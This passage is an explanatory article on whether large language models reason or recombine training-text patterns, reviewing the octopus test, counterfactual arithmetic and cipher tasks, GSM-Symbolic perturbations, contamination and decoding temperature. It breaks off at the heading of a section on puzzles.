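# Do Language Models Reason About Content or Recombine Patterns from Their Training Text?

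## The question and how it can be tested

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because these models learn from text that people wrote, researchers disagree about where their correct answers come from. Some think a model reassembles patterns from its training text. Others think it can work out an answer from what the words are about, much as a person who has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. One way to test this is to give a model problems unlike those in its training text, which it should fail if it reassembles patterns but not if it applies a method. A related question is what determines which version a model gives when its training text contradicts itself.

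### How a model learns and answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over several colours after "My favourite colour is". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

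The model first learns its probabilities in pretraining, from a very large corpus. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. It measures the error by cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so confident mistakes produce large errors. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the result is an approximation to the probabilities of language given its context, not a table of ready-made replies.

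A model at this stage is a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, on people's preferences between replies, or on rewards for correct results. Lin points out that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter.

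A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in post-training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe the usual training method in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, using DeepSeek R1 as their example. The model writes attempts at a problem, each consisting of intermediate text followed by an answer, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. This method doesn't guarantee that the intermediate text is correct, which is one reason to doubt that the text records how the model got its answer.

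Such a model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend on what led to correct answers as well as on what people tend to write. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether "next-token predictor" is still an adequate description.

### The sceptical arguments

The best-known argument that language models do not understand text predates today's models. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as an open window, a bank account, or an imaginary world. A system trained only on form receives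 the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn to match them, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus does not know what a rope or a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A accepts this because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases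 A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here because the task requires connecting words to things.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice. This counts against their claim that a learner without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because a learner that generalizes doesn't need to memorize them all. It doesn't affect their definition of meaning. They also considered a program that learns to translate from separate, unpaired texts in two languages. They acknowledged that high accuracy would seem to contradict their argument, but said it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, no test score can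 establish whether a model has meaning in their sense.

The argument also covers fewer systems than is often assumed. Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from data with added information about meaning, such as pairs of sentences labelled to show whether one follows from the other. They argued that, for the same reason, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of inputs and outputs, could not run a program. They then conceded that real code contains unit tests, which specify what a program should return, and that a learner able to interpret them would have partial access to meaning. Human ratings and machine-checked answers add comparable information, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

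*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical position its lasting name. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that any coherence comes from the reader, who is used to language that comes from a speaker. The paper dealt mainly with the social and environmental harms of large models, and discussed BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries. People have since used "stochastic parrot" as a general theory of what all such systems can do, which Lin calls a folk theory.

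Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gives a more specific account in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he calls what models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly the record it stored, a language model reconstructs a completion word by word from probabilities. It therefore mixes material from many sources and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce even a text it has read. On this view, the mixing produces both novelty and error. His evidence came from planning puzzles in which a program must stack blocks into a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them, and its score collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that does not hinder ordinary planning software.

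GPT-4 is several generations old, and Kambhampati's position has softened. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine, for its essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that reasoning models sit "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. An OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May, and the company's Sébastien Bubeck replied in the same essay that critical results on earlier models reflect a training quirk that newer models do not share.

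### Why prediction might require more than patterns

The main reply to the sceptics also starts from the fact that models learn by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. For example, a shop receipt ends with the total. A model can predict the totals of receipts it has seen by storing them, but there are far too many possible receipts to store, and the way to predict the total of a new one is to add up the prices. Text about arithmetic, chess or human motives also has many places where the next word depends on something the preceding words describe.

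The reply shows that a model could learn to reason by predicting text. But training lowers prediction error by any means the network finds, including shortcuts that work on most of the corpus. Sutskever's claim therefore depends on the word "well". Near-perfect prediction of receipts requires addition, while fairly good prediction may require only learning what totals usually look like.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have also questioned the definition of meaning behind the octopus test. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has touched a prime number or seen justice, yet people use both terms competently, and a network trained on text could acquire such relations. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that "trained only on form" is misleading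 if it suggests that the training text is just meaningless marks, since human writing bears traces of its use in the world. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen offer another reply, that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community whose words have a history. Models trained on that community's writing may refer to things in the same way.

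*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) comes close to a direct test of Bender and Koller's Java example. Jin and Rinard trained a network only to predict the text of small programs that steer a robot-like marker around a grid. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity and used it to identify the states that the programs pass through as they run, with accuracy that grew over training. The training text never showed those intermediate states, but it did include a few examples of starting and finishing grids before each program. Bender and Koller had conceded that this sort of partial information might help, but they thought a network would also need to be equipped to interpret it, and this one was not. The result weakens the claim that prediction cannot lead to a program's meaning, at least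 where the text includes some evidence of what the programs do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in a 2022 survey, before most of this evidence existed, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It is hard to base an experiment on the word "understand", but experimenters can measure how a model's success changes when the problem changes.

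### A scale from recall to procedure

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, say that there is "no bright line" between pattern matching and reasoning, and that at a sufficiently abstract level almost anything a model does counts as matching a pattern. They therefore tested only the strong parrot claim, that associations between words and other surface regularities explain everything the models do. They described invented languages with rare or unknown features to GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama without sample sentences, so familiar word patterns often favored the wrong output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the description, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. These are not the strongest models of 2026, but the claim under test was that no such model can do this, so one clear success refutes it. The experiment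 does not show how far beyond surface patterns the models go.

Four points on a scale make that question more precise, and the arithmetic problem (7 - 4) * 7 = 21 can illustrate all four.

In verbatim recall, the model reproduces "(7 - 4) * 7 = 21" because that line was in its training text. This is memorization, which means that the model gives an answer because that answer, or nearly the same text, was in its training data. If the line came from a test that researchers later use, the test is contaminated, and a good score on it shows little about whether the model can reason.

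In template filling, the model has learned a frame with a subtraction in brackets followed by a multiplication. It fills this frame with the remembered facts that 7 - 4 is 3 and 3 * 7 is 21. It can do this even if the whole line never appeared in the training text.

A collection of narrow heuristics finds the product of 3 and 7 in a stranger way. One rule is that a number ending in 3 times a number ending in 7 gives a result ending in 1. Another is that the product of two numbers of about this size lies between 15 and 25. Neither rule gives the exact product, but 21 is the only whole number that satisfies both.

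A general procedure works out the bracket, keeps the result, and multiplies digit by digit with carrying, whatever the numbers are. It may still use memory for its smallest steps, as people do with the times tables.

Template filling and collections of heuristics are both forms of recombination, in which a model builds an answer from learned fragments without using a general procedure. Generalization, meaning success on cases that differ from the training data, comes in degrees, and even a template generalizes to new small numbers. Every method gives 21 for the original sum, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. It tested analytical skill the first time an interviewer asked it, but afterwards it mostly tested whether the candidate had studied lists of interview questions.

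Changing the sum distinguishes reasoning from recombining patterns. A tester can change the numbers, as in (68 - 29) * 47, which is 1833. The tester can also put the sum into words, such as a shop that has seven eggs, drops four and sells the rest at seven cents each, or make it longer, as in ((9 - 2) * 3 - 5) * 4, which is 64.

| Method | New numbers | New wording | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|
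| Verbatim recall | Fails, or gives the answer to a similar line | Fails unless the same story was in the text | Fails |
| Template filling | Right for small numbers, wrong where no stored fact fits | Right if a known story type fits; an irrelevant number may land in a slot | Fails abruptly once no frame fits |
| Narrow heuristics | Often close, for example 1823 or 1843, with the right size and last digit | Mostly right, with errors where the wording triggers the wrong rule | Declines as small errors build up |
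| General procedure | Right | Right, if the model turns the story into the correct sum | Right, apart from slips |

The last column is easy to misread, because errors also accumulate when a model follows a procedure. If a procedure is right 99% of the time at each step and one error spoils the result, it completes 2 steps correctly 98% of the time, 20 steps 82% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. A falling score on long problems is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a procedure, unless the experimenter also knows the error rate per step. Conversely, a large enough collection of heuristics can cover every case in a test and be mistaken for a procedure until someone tries a case the heuristics don't cover.

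Behaviour alone may not settle such cases, so researchers also look for what caused the answer. They search the training text for it, or use an influence function to estimate how the output would change if one training document had counted for more or less. They also train small models on text they fully control, and examine the calculations inside the network. A model may well recall the answer to one sum and use a procedure for another, so any conclusion must specify the task and the model. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not they call it reasoning.

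### When the training text disagrees

For some decades before 1956, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. The correct number is 46. The mixture proportion is the share of training examples that express one of two conflicting views. If 60% of the passages about the chromosome number in a corpus give 48 and 40% give 46, the mixture proportion is 60% for the error.

A model trained on this corpus might show frequency matching, giving 48 in 60% of its answers and 46 in the rest. It might instead show amplification, giving 48 in 80% or all of its answers, so that the majority view has a larger share of the output than of the input. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that models would "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". The model might also follow cues in the prompt, giving 48 after "From a textbook of 1940" and 46 after the name of a modern journal.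 Or it might favour the correct answer and give 46 even though most of the relevant text has 48.

A model that follows cues may still only be matching frequencies. It predicts each token from everything before it, so it can match the frequencies within each kind of source separately, giving 48 a probability of 60% when the prompt has no hint of a date and close to zero when the prompt has a recent date. Favouring the truth is harder, because a model that has only text cannot count chromosomes. It could, however, use the fact that true statements tend to agree with one another, while unrelated mistakes do not. This would not help it detect a coherent error, which is a falsehood produced by one consistent rule. For example, textbooks that gave 48 chromosomes also gave the consistent figures of 24 pairs and 24 chromosomes in each egg cell.

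Pretraining by itself pushes towards frequency matching. Suppose the two answers follow identical contexts, and the model gives 48 the probability p and 46 the probability 1 - p. Its average cross-entropy on this token is

-0.6 ln p - 0.4 ln(1 - p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The cost there is 0.67; at p = 0.9 it is 0.98. Exaggerating the majority makes the model a worse predictor of its own training text. If its answers exaggerate the majority all the same, the cause must lie elsewhere: in imperfect learning, in post-training, or in the way the program turns probabilities into words.

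### From probabilities to a single answer

That last step is called decoding, and a setting called temperature, written T, usually controls it. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j).

The program then draws a token at random with the new probabilities. Suppose a single token decides between a majority answer A, with probability 0.6, and a minority answer B, with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and A appears 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the program squares both probabilities and divides each square by their sum, so A appears 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69% of the time. At 0.7, the setting that Zimmerman and colleagues used, A appears 64% of the time. Greedy decoding, which is the limit as the temperature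 approaches zero, always takes the most probable token, so A appears 100% of the time.

So a model that has learned the mixture exactly can still give the majority view in every answer. Lin similarly disputes the common description of language models as "the average of the internet". Lin argues that bland, conventional output often comes from a low temperature or greedy decoding, which product makers choose, and that the rarer alternatives remain in the model's learned probabilities.

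The result depends on one token deciding the answer. Suppose 60% of the passages give answer A, half of them writing it as "48" and half as "forty-eight", while the other 40% give answer B, always written "46". The first token of the answer then has probability 0.3 for each form of A and 0.4 for B. Greedy decoding now gives B every time, although most of the text supports A. At temperature 0.5, A keeps a slight lead with 0.18 / 0.34, or 53%. To find out what a model learned from conflicting text, an experimenter therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, or draw many samples at temperature 1 and count them by meaning.

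## Tests that alter familiar problems

Many experiments change a familiar problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. Researchers usually take a task that models do well, keep its logic, and change either its surface (names, numbers, wording) or one of its rules.

Addition in an unusual number base is a good example. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the procedure is the one children learn at school, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a model that answers 89 has clearly gone back to base 10.

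### Familiar tasks with one changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues built eleven tasks of this kind, which they called counterfactual tasks. Each one changes a condition that most text takes for granted, such as base 10 in arithmetic, but keeps the method of solution the same. They tested early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which predate reasoning models.

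A model might fail such a task only because it misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also gave each model an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20). The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on that check and on two-digit sums.

| Base | Next-number check | Sums, direct answer | Sums, step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
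|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 98 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 11 | 91 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but could not usually add in it. The other models did worse, and Claude's accuracy fell from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9.

GPT-4's scores follow how common a base is in text more closely than how hard it is, which is good evidence that the model depended on its training text. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 addition may be slightly harder than base 10 because the sums have more digits on average. But sums in base 8 have even more digits, and GPT-4 scored 82.3% on those.

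The last column of the table shows that GPT-4 scored much higher when the prompt included worked examples. Sixteen examples raised its score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, and a single example raised its score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so GPT-4 could evidently follow most of the procedure in an unfamiliar base once shown how, and its first scores understate its ability. Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap that remained after 16 examples. They also found that models which did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, and concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in one model.

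Performance also dropped on the other ten tasks, by widely varying amounts. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% of the time for an invented variant of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. It gave the right coordinates for objects in a room 98% of the time with the usual compass directions, 71% with north and south swapped, and 9% with the whole compass rotated 180 degrees. In one drawing task, GPT-4 had to turn a picture upside down, including a line at the top. It sometimes moved the line correctly but left the pictured house or penguin upright.

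### Ciphers and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding takes the same skill whatever the shift. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 at every shift from 1 to 25, using 100 encoded sentences from a news site at each. Each prompt included the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, only 2% at a shift of 2, and 76% at a shift of 3. It decoded at least half at a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% at every other shift.

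People mostly write about shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums customarily use 13. Difficulty cannot explain the result, since 2 lies between 1 and 3, and GPT-4 did better at 13 than at many smaller shifts. Spelling was not the obstacle either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly. This experiment comes closest, of all the older ones, to showing that a model had learned particular cases of a method without learning the method.

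McCoy and colleagues also varied how ordinary the hidden message was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were normal sentences, but 13% of those that were jumbled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They had predicted this from the fact that the model learned by predicting text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a coded message stands for a given text is proportional to

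P(coded message | text) × P(text).

A shift cipher is exact, so the first factor is 1 for the correct text and 0 for every other, and how common a text is makes no difference. But suppose a model is slightly unsure of its decoding. It sets the first factor at 0.9 for the correct but unusual text, and at 0.1 for a fluent wrong text that is 100 times as likely to occur in writing. Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 10, so the wrong text gets about 92% of the probability. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour resembles that of a system that computes these two factors, not that the network computes them.

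GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." The first four words have the right lengths and one of them is correct, but the rest is made up. The effect also appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a normal sentence and 53% when it was not. It joined the first letters of seven words correctly 76% of the time and the second letters 3% of the time.

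*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports results from the same tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than its predecessors on many of them, but like them, it did better on common tasks and probable answers than on rare ones. Post-training for reasoning therefore reduced the effect of text prediction without removing it. The effect can only appear where a model still makes mistakes, so it should become harder to detect on these tasks as models approach perfect scores.

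### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

The most widely discussed tests of this type use GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 short arithmetic word problems released in 2021. Because GSM8K is so popular, later models may have been trained on its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview.

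The scores varied more than the changes seemed to justify. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of versions than on its worst. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. Most models also scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the new versions, as contamination would produce, but the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless suggested that current models generally imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

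A later reanalysis weakened this part of the case. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight performed significantly differently on the original and new problems. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said they kept the ranges close to the originals. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so part of any drop may be unrelated to memorization. The eight models also failed in different ways. Some made arithmetic errors, for example, while others mixed up what the numbers referred to.

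Mirzadeh and colleagues then lengthened the problems by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell with each addition, though a longer calculation also allows more mistakes. The researchers thought accuracy fell faster than the extra steps could explain, but acknowledged that a clause does not correspond to exactly one step.

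GSM-Symbolic reports that models become less accurate when a math problem includes an irrelevant fact. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Filling in a template would produce this kind of mistake. The small model Phi-3-mini lost over 65% of its accuracy on such problems, and o1-preview also lost a significant amount. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers, though others improved considerably.

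The effect appeared again in later experiments, but it was much smaller. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a new version of the test with newly written clauses and two controls, one using neutral filler that contained a number and the other using filler without digits. A misleading clause like the one about the small kiwis, whose number seems relevant, reduced accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Filler with a number reduced it by 5 to 7 points, and filler without digits had no measurable effect.

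*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests of seven kinds of change, applied in increasing strength to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models handled most of the rewording. The large drops of 2024 are therefore better evidence about the weaker models of that year than about language models in general.

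### Removing the right option and editing one number

Some newer tests try to remove the answer a model may have memorized. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, took multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell in all 16 models they tested, by 10% to 93%, and several large models scored below chance.

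A model that guessed at random would score at chance, so something must have drawn the models that scored below chance towards wrong options. They may have picked whichever option most resembled the missing answer, or avoided "None of the other answers" because it is rarely right in real exams. Both would be habits learned from text. The test doesn't always require reasoning by elimination, which is what Sánchez Salido and colleagues say it measures. Someone who knows that Jupiter is the largest planet can see at once that Mars, Venus and Earth are all wrong.

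The researchers also compared a public set of questions with a private one that models were unlikely to have seen. The models did slightly better on the private questions in their original form, so having seen questions before was not the main reason for their high scores. But their scores fell more on the public questions when the right option was removed, which suggests that some of those answers came from memory. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but scores fell much less for recent models with post-training for reasoning than for the others.

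Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a comparable change on software in *RepoReasoner*. They took automated tests from real Python projects, hid the value that a piece of code should return, and had seven models predict it. When they rewrote the inputs and outputs but left the code's logic unchanged, all seven models did worse, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt to detect a model repeating an old answer. They tested three small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. For each model, they selected the problems it could answer without writing out any reasoning, since it is most likely to have memorized these. They then changed one number in each problem so that the old answer should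 be wrong.

When the models had to answer immediately, they gave the original problem's answer in about 30% of cases. The largest model did so in 32% of cases in English and 37% in Swahili, but in 20% or less in most languages when it could write out its reasoning first. These figures overstate the role of memory, because about 10% of the edits had accidentally left the correct answer unchanged, and because the researchers drew ten answers to each question, which gave the old answer more chances to appear.

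Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. Their evidence supports this only indirectly, because they counted how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they got the new one right. A second test, in which they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, adds a little support. The largest model still solved between 76% and 91% of the problems in each language without writing out any steps. Its success therefore did not depend on the exact wording, although a model that remembered the gist of a problem and its answer would also pass this test.

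### What a drop in accuracy can show

One of the largest recent drops in performance comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2026), in which Shelat, Raval and colleagues asked models to design finite automata, a topic in the theory of computation. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. A typical textbook exercise asks for one that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third letter from the end is a. The machine has to keep track of the last three letters, each of which can be a or b, so it needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

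Shelat and colleagues collected 90 automata exercises whose solutions are available online and made 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of these by hand and had a program generate the other 120 from random machines. The three models they tested answered every factual question about automata correctly, but their designs were much worse on the new exercises than on those with solutions online.

| Model | Published exercises | New exercises |
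|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |

They infer that success on such tasks mostly reflects memorization. A simple calculation shows what this inference assumes. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of the published exercises, and solves the rest with a procedure that works with probability q. Its accuracy on published exercises is then r + (1 - r)q. On new exercises it can recall nothing, so its accuracy is q. This gives

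r = (published accuracy - new accuracy) / (1 - new accuracy).

For Grok, r is 0.304 / 0.409, or about 74%. On this reading, Grok had memorized about three quarters of the published answers, but it also had a method that solved 59% of exercises it had never seen. Guessing almost never produces a working automaton, so even a large drop is compatible with a good deal of real problem-solving.

The calculation also assumes that the new exercises are no harder than the old ones. If they are harder, Grok's procedure might work 89.5% of the time on the published exercises and 59.1% on the new ones without any recall. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the gap comes from recall or from difficulty.

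The new exercises were probably harder. Shelat and colleagues rated 41% of them as hard, which for the computer-generated ones meant deeply nested formulas and machines with at least 13 states. After a model failed, they gave it up to three hints, starting with examples of strings that its machine had classified wrongly. Grok repaired 85% of its failures on easy exercises after that first hint, whereas between 39% and 54% of the models' failures on hard ones remained after all three. Shelat and colleagues also counted running out of time as a failure, and their published program limits each reply to 4,000 tokens, which can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. A fairer test would compare published and new exercises of the same size. The same problem affects experiments that use longer and longer puzzles.

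Altered problems can also make a model look better than it is. As Wu and colleagues point out, nobody can be sure that the unusual version is missing from the training text. The problem grows as researchers publish their tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues put their templates online in 2024, so a later model that does well on GSM-Symbolic may have been trained on it. Newly written versions, such as the 2026 test with the extra clauses, are more informative.

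The pattern of a drop in accuracy is therefore more useful than its size. If a model gives the original answer to an edited problem, or can decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, memory explains the result better than difficulty does. If accuracy declines as problems get bigger, either could explain it.

### Believable conclusions and human error

Most of these tests assume that a system which really reasons would ignore irrelevant changes, but people often don't ignore them. For example, many people accept the argument that all birds lay eggs, ducks lay eggs, and therefore ducks are birds, because they know that the conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since replacing ducks with turtles keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. Psychologists call it a content effect when what an argument is about influences a judgement that should depend only on its form.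 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models also judge a syllogism partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in a set of 81 logic problems. GPT-4 solved 98.8% of them in their original form, where the premises mostly agree with common sense, and 82.7% when they were rewritten with false premises. In a separate analysis of the original problems, all four models were right more often when the conclusion that followed from the premises was also the one they believed to be true. Their answers seem to have depended partly on the conclusion itself, regardless of the premises.

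Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, use such parallels to challenge the distinction between reasoning and pattern matching. They gave 142 people and 46 models short stories about everyday events and asked them to choose the more likely of two words to fill a gap. In one story, Ali turns on the stove with soup on it, and the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". In another, the soup is on the table, so the right answer is "colder". People chose the right word 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

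People and models tended to fail on the same stories. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google that scored 61%, resembled people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and theirs across question types. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both were also better at judging whether Chicago is still north of someone who turns around than whether a painting is. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and gave reasons for them, so inattention doesn't explain the human errors.

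Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the story mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relevant relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads greatly reduced a model's resemblance to people, whereas switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did. They conclude that models reason in human-like ways because models match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning probably works by pattern matching too.

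People can reason, yet irrelevant content also causes them to make mistakes, so such mistakes don't prove that a system cannot reason. The kiwi problem therefore cannot settle by itself whether language models reason, however many of them get it wrong.

The claim that people and models share a mechanism is less certain. Studdiford and Lupyan could switch off parts of a network but not parts of a person, so their evidence about people is that they make similar mistakes, which different mechanisms might produce. Much of the resemblance is that both are swayed by irrelevant content, so removing the attention heads that respond to such content would probably weaken the resemblance even if people use a different mechanism.

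Some of the human mistakes may also be sensible interpretations. When the story had stew on the table instead of soup, fewer than 1% of participants said that the stew would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. If participants had been confused, the figure would have been nearer 50%. They more likely assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove. A pupil who subtracts the five small kiwis may be reasoning the same way, because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked for the more likely answer rather than the correct one.

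The comparison with people also does not explain the strangest results. McCoy and colleagues note that we would expect someone who can decode one shift cipher to decode any other, but GPT-4 could not. Plausible stories are known to mislead people, but someone who can count one and three places along the alphabet does not typically fail to count two. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their altered tasks, but they suspect that people would also do worse at first and recover given enough time.

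The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study fit the human pattern less well because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. The researchers suggest that better post-training may have taught these models to form the right abstraction for each task. However, they did not examine these models' internals, and their experiments on smaller models cannot confirm this explanation.

They also point out that people can reconsider and see that they were wrong, and that people follow learned procedures with pen and paper for arithmetic and formal logic. If both people and models match patterns most of the time, it matters more whether a model can also follow a procedure when a task requires one. The fairest human comparison for a reasoning model is then a person who has time and something to write on.

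## Unfamiliar puzzles, longer puzzles and the role of written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a reasoning model can follow a procedure by choosing a puzzle with simple rules and making it longer and longer. They have also used puzzles and games nobody had seen before, or altered a model's chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it.

### Apple's four puzzles

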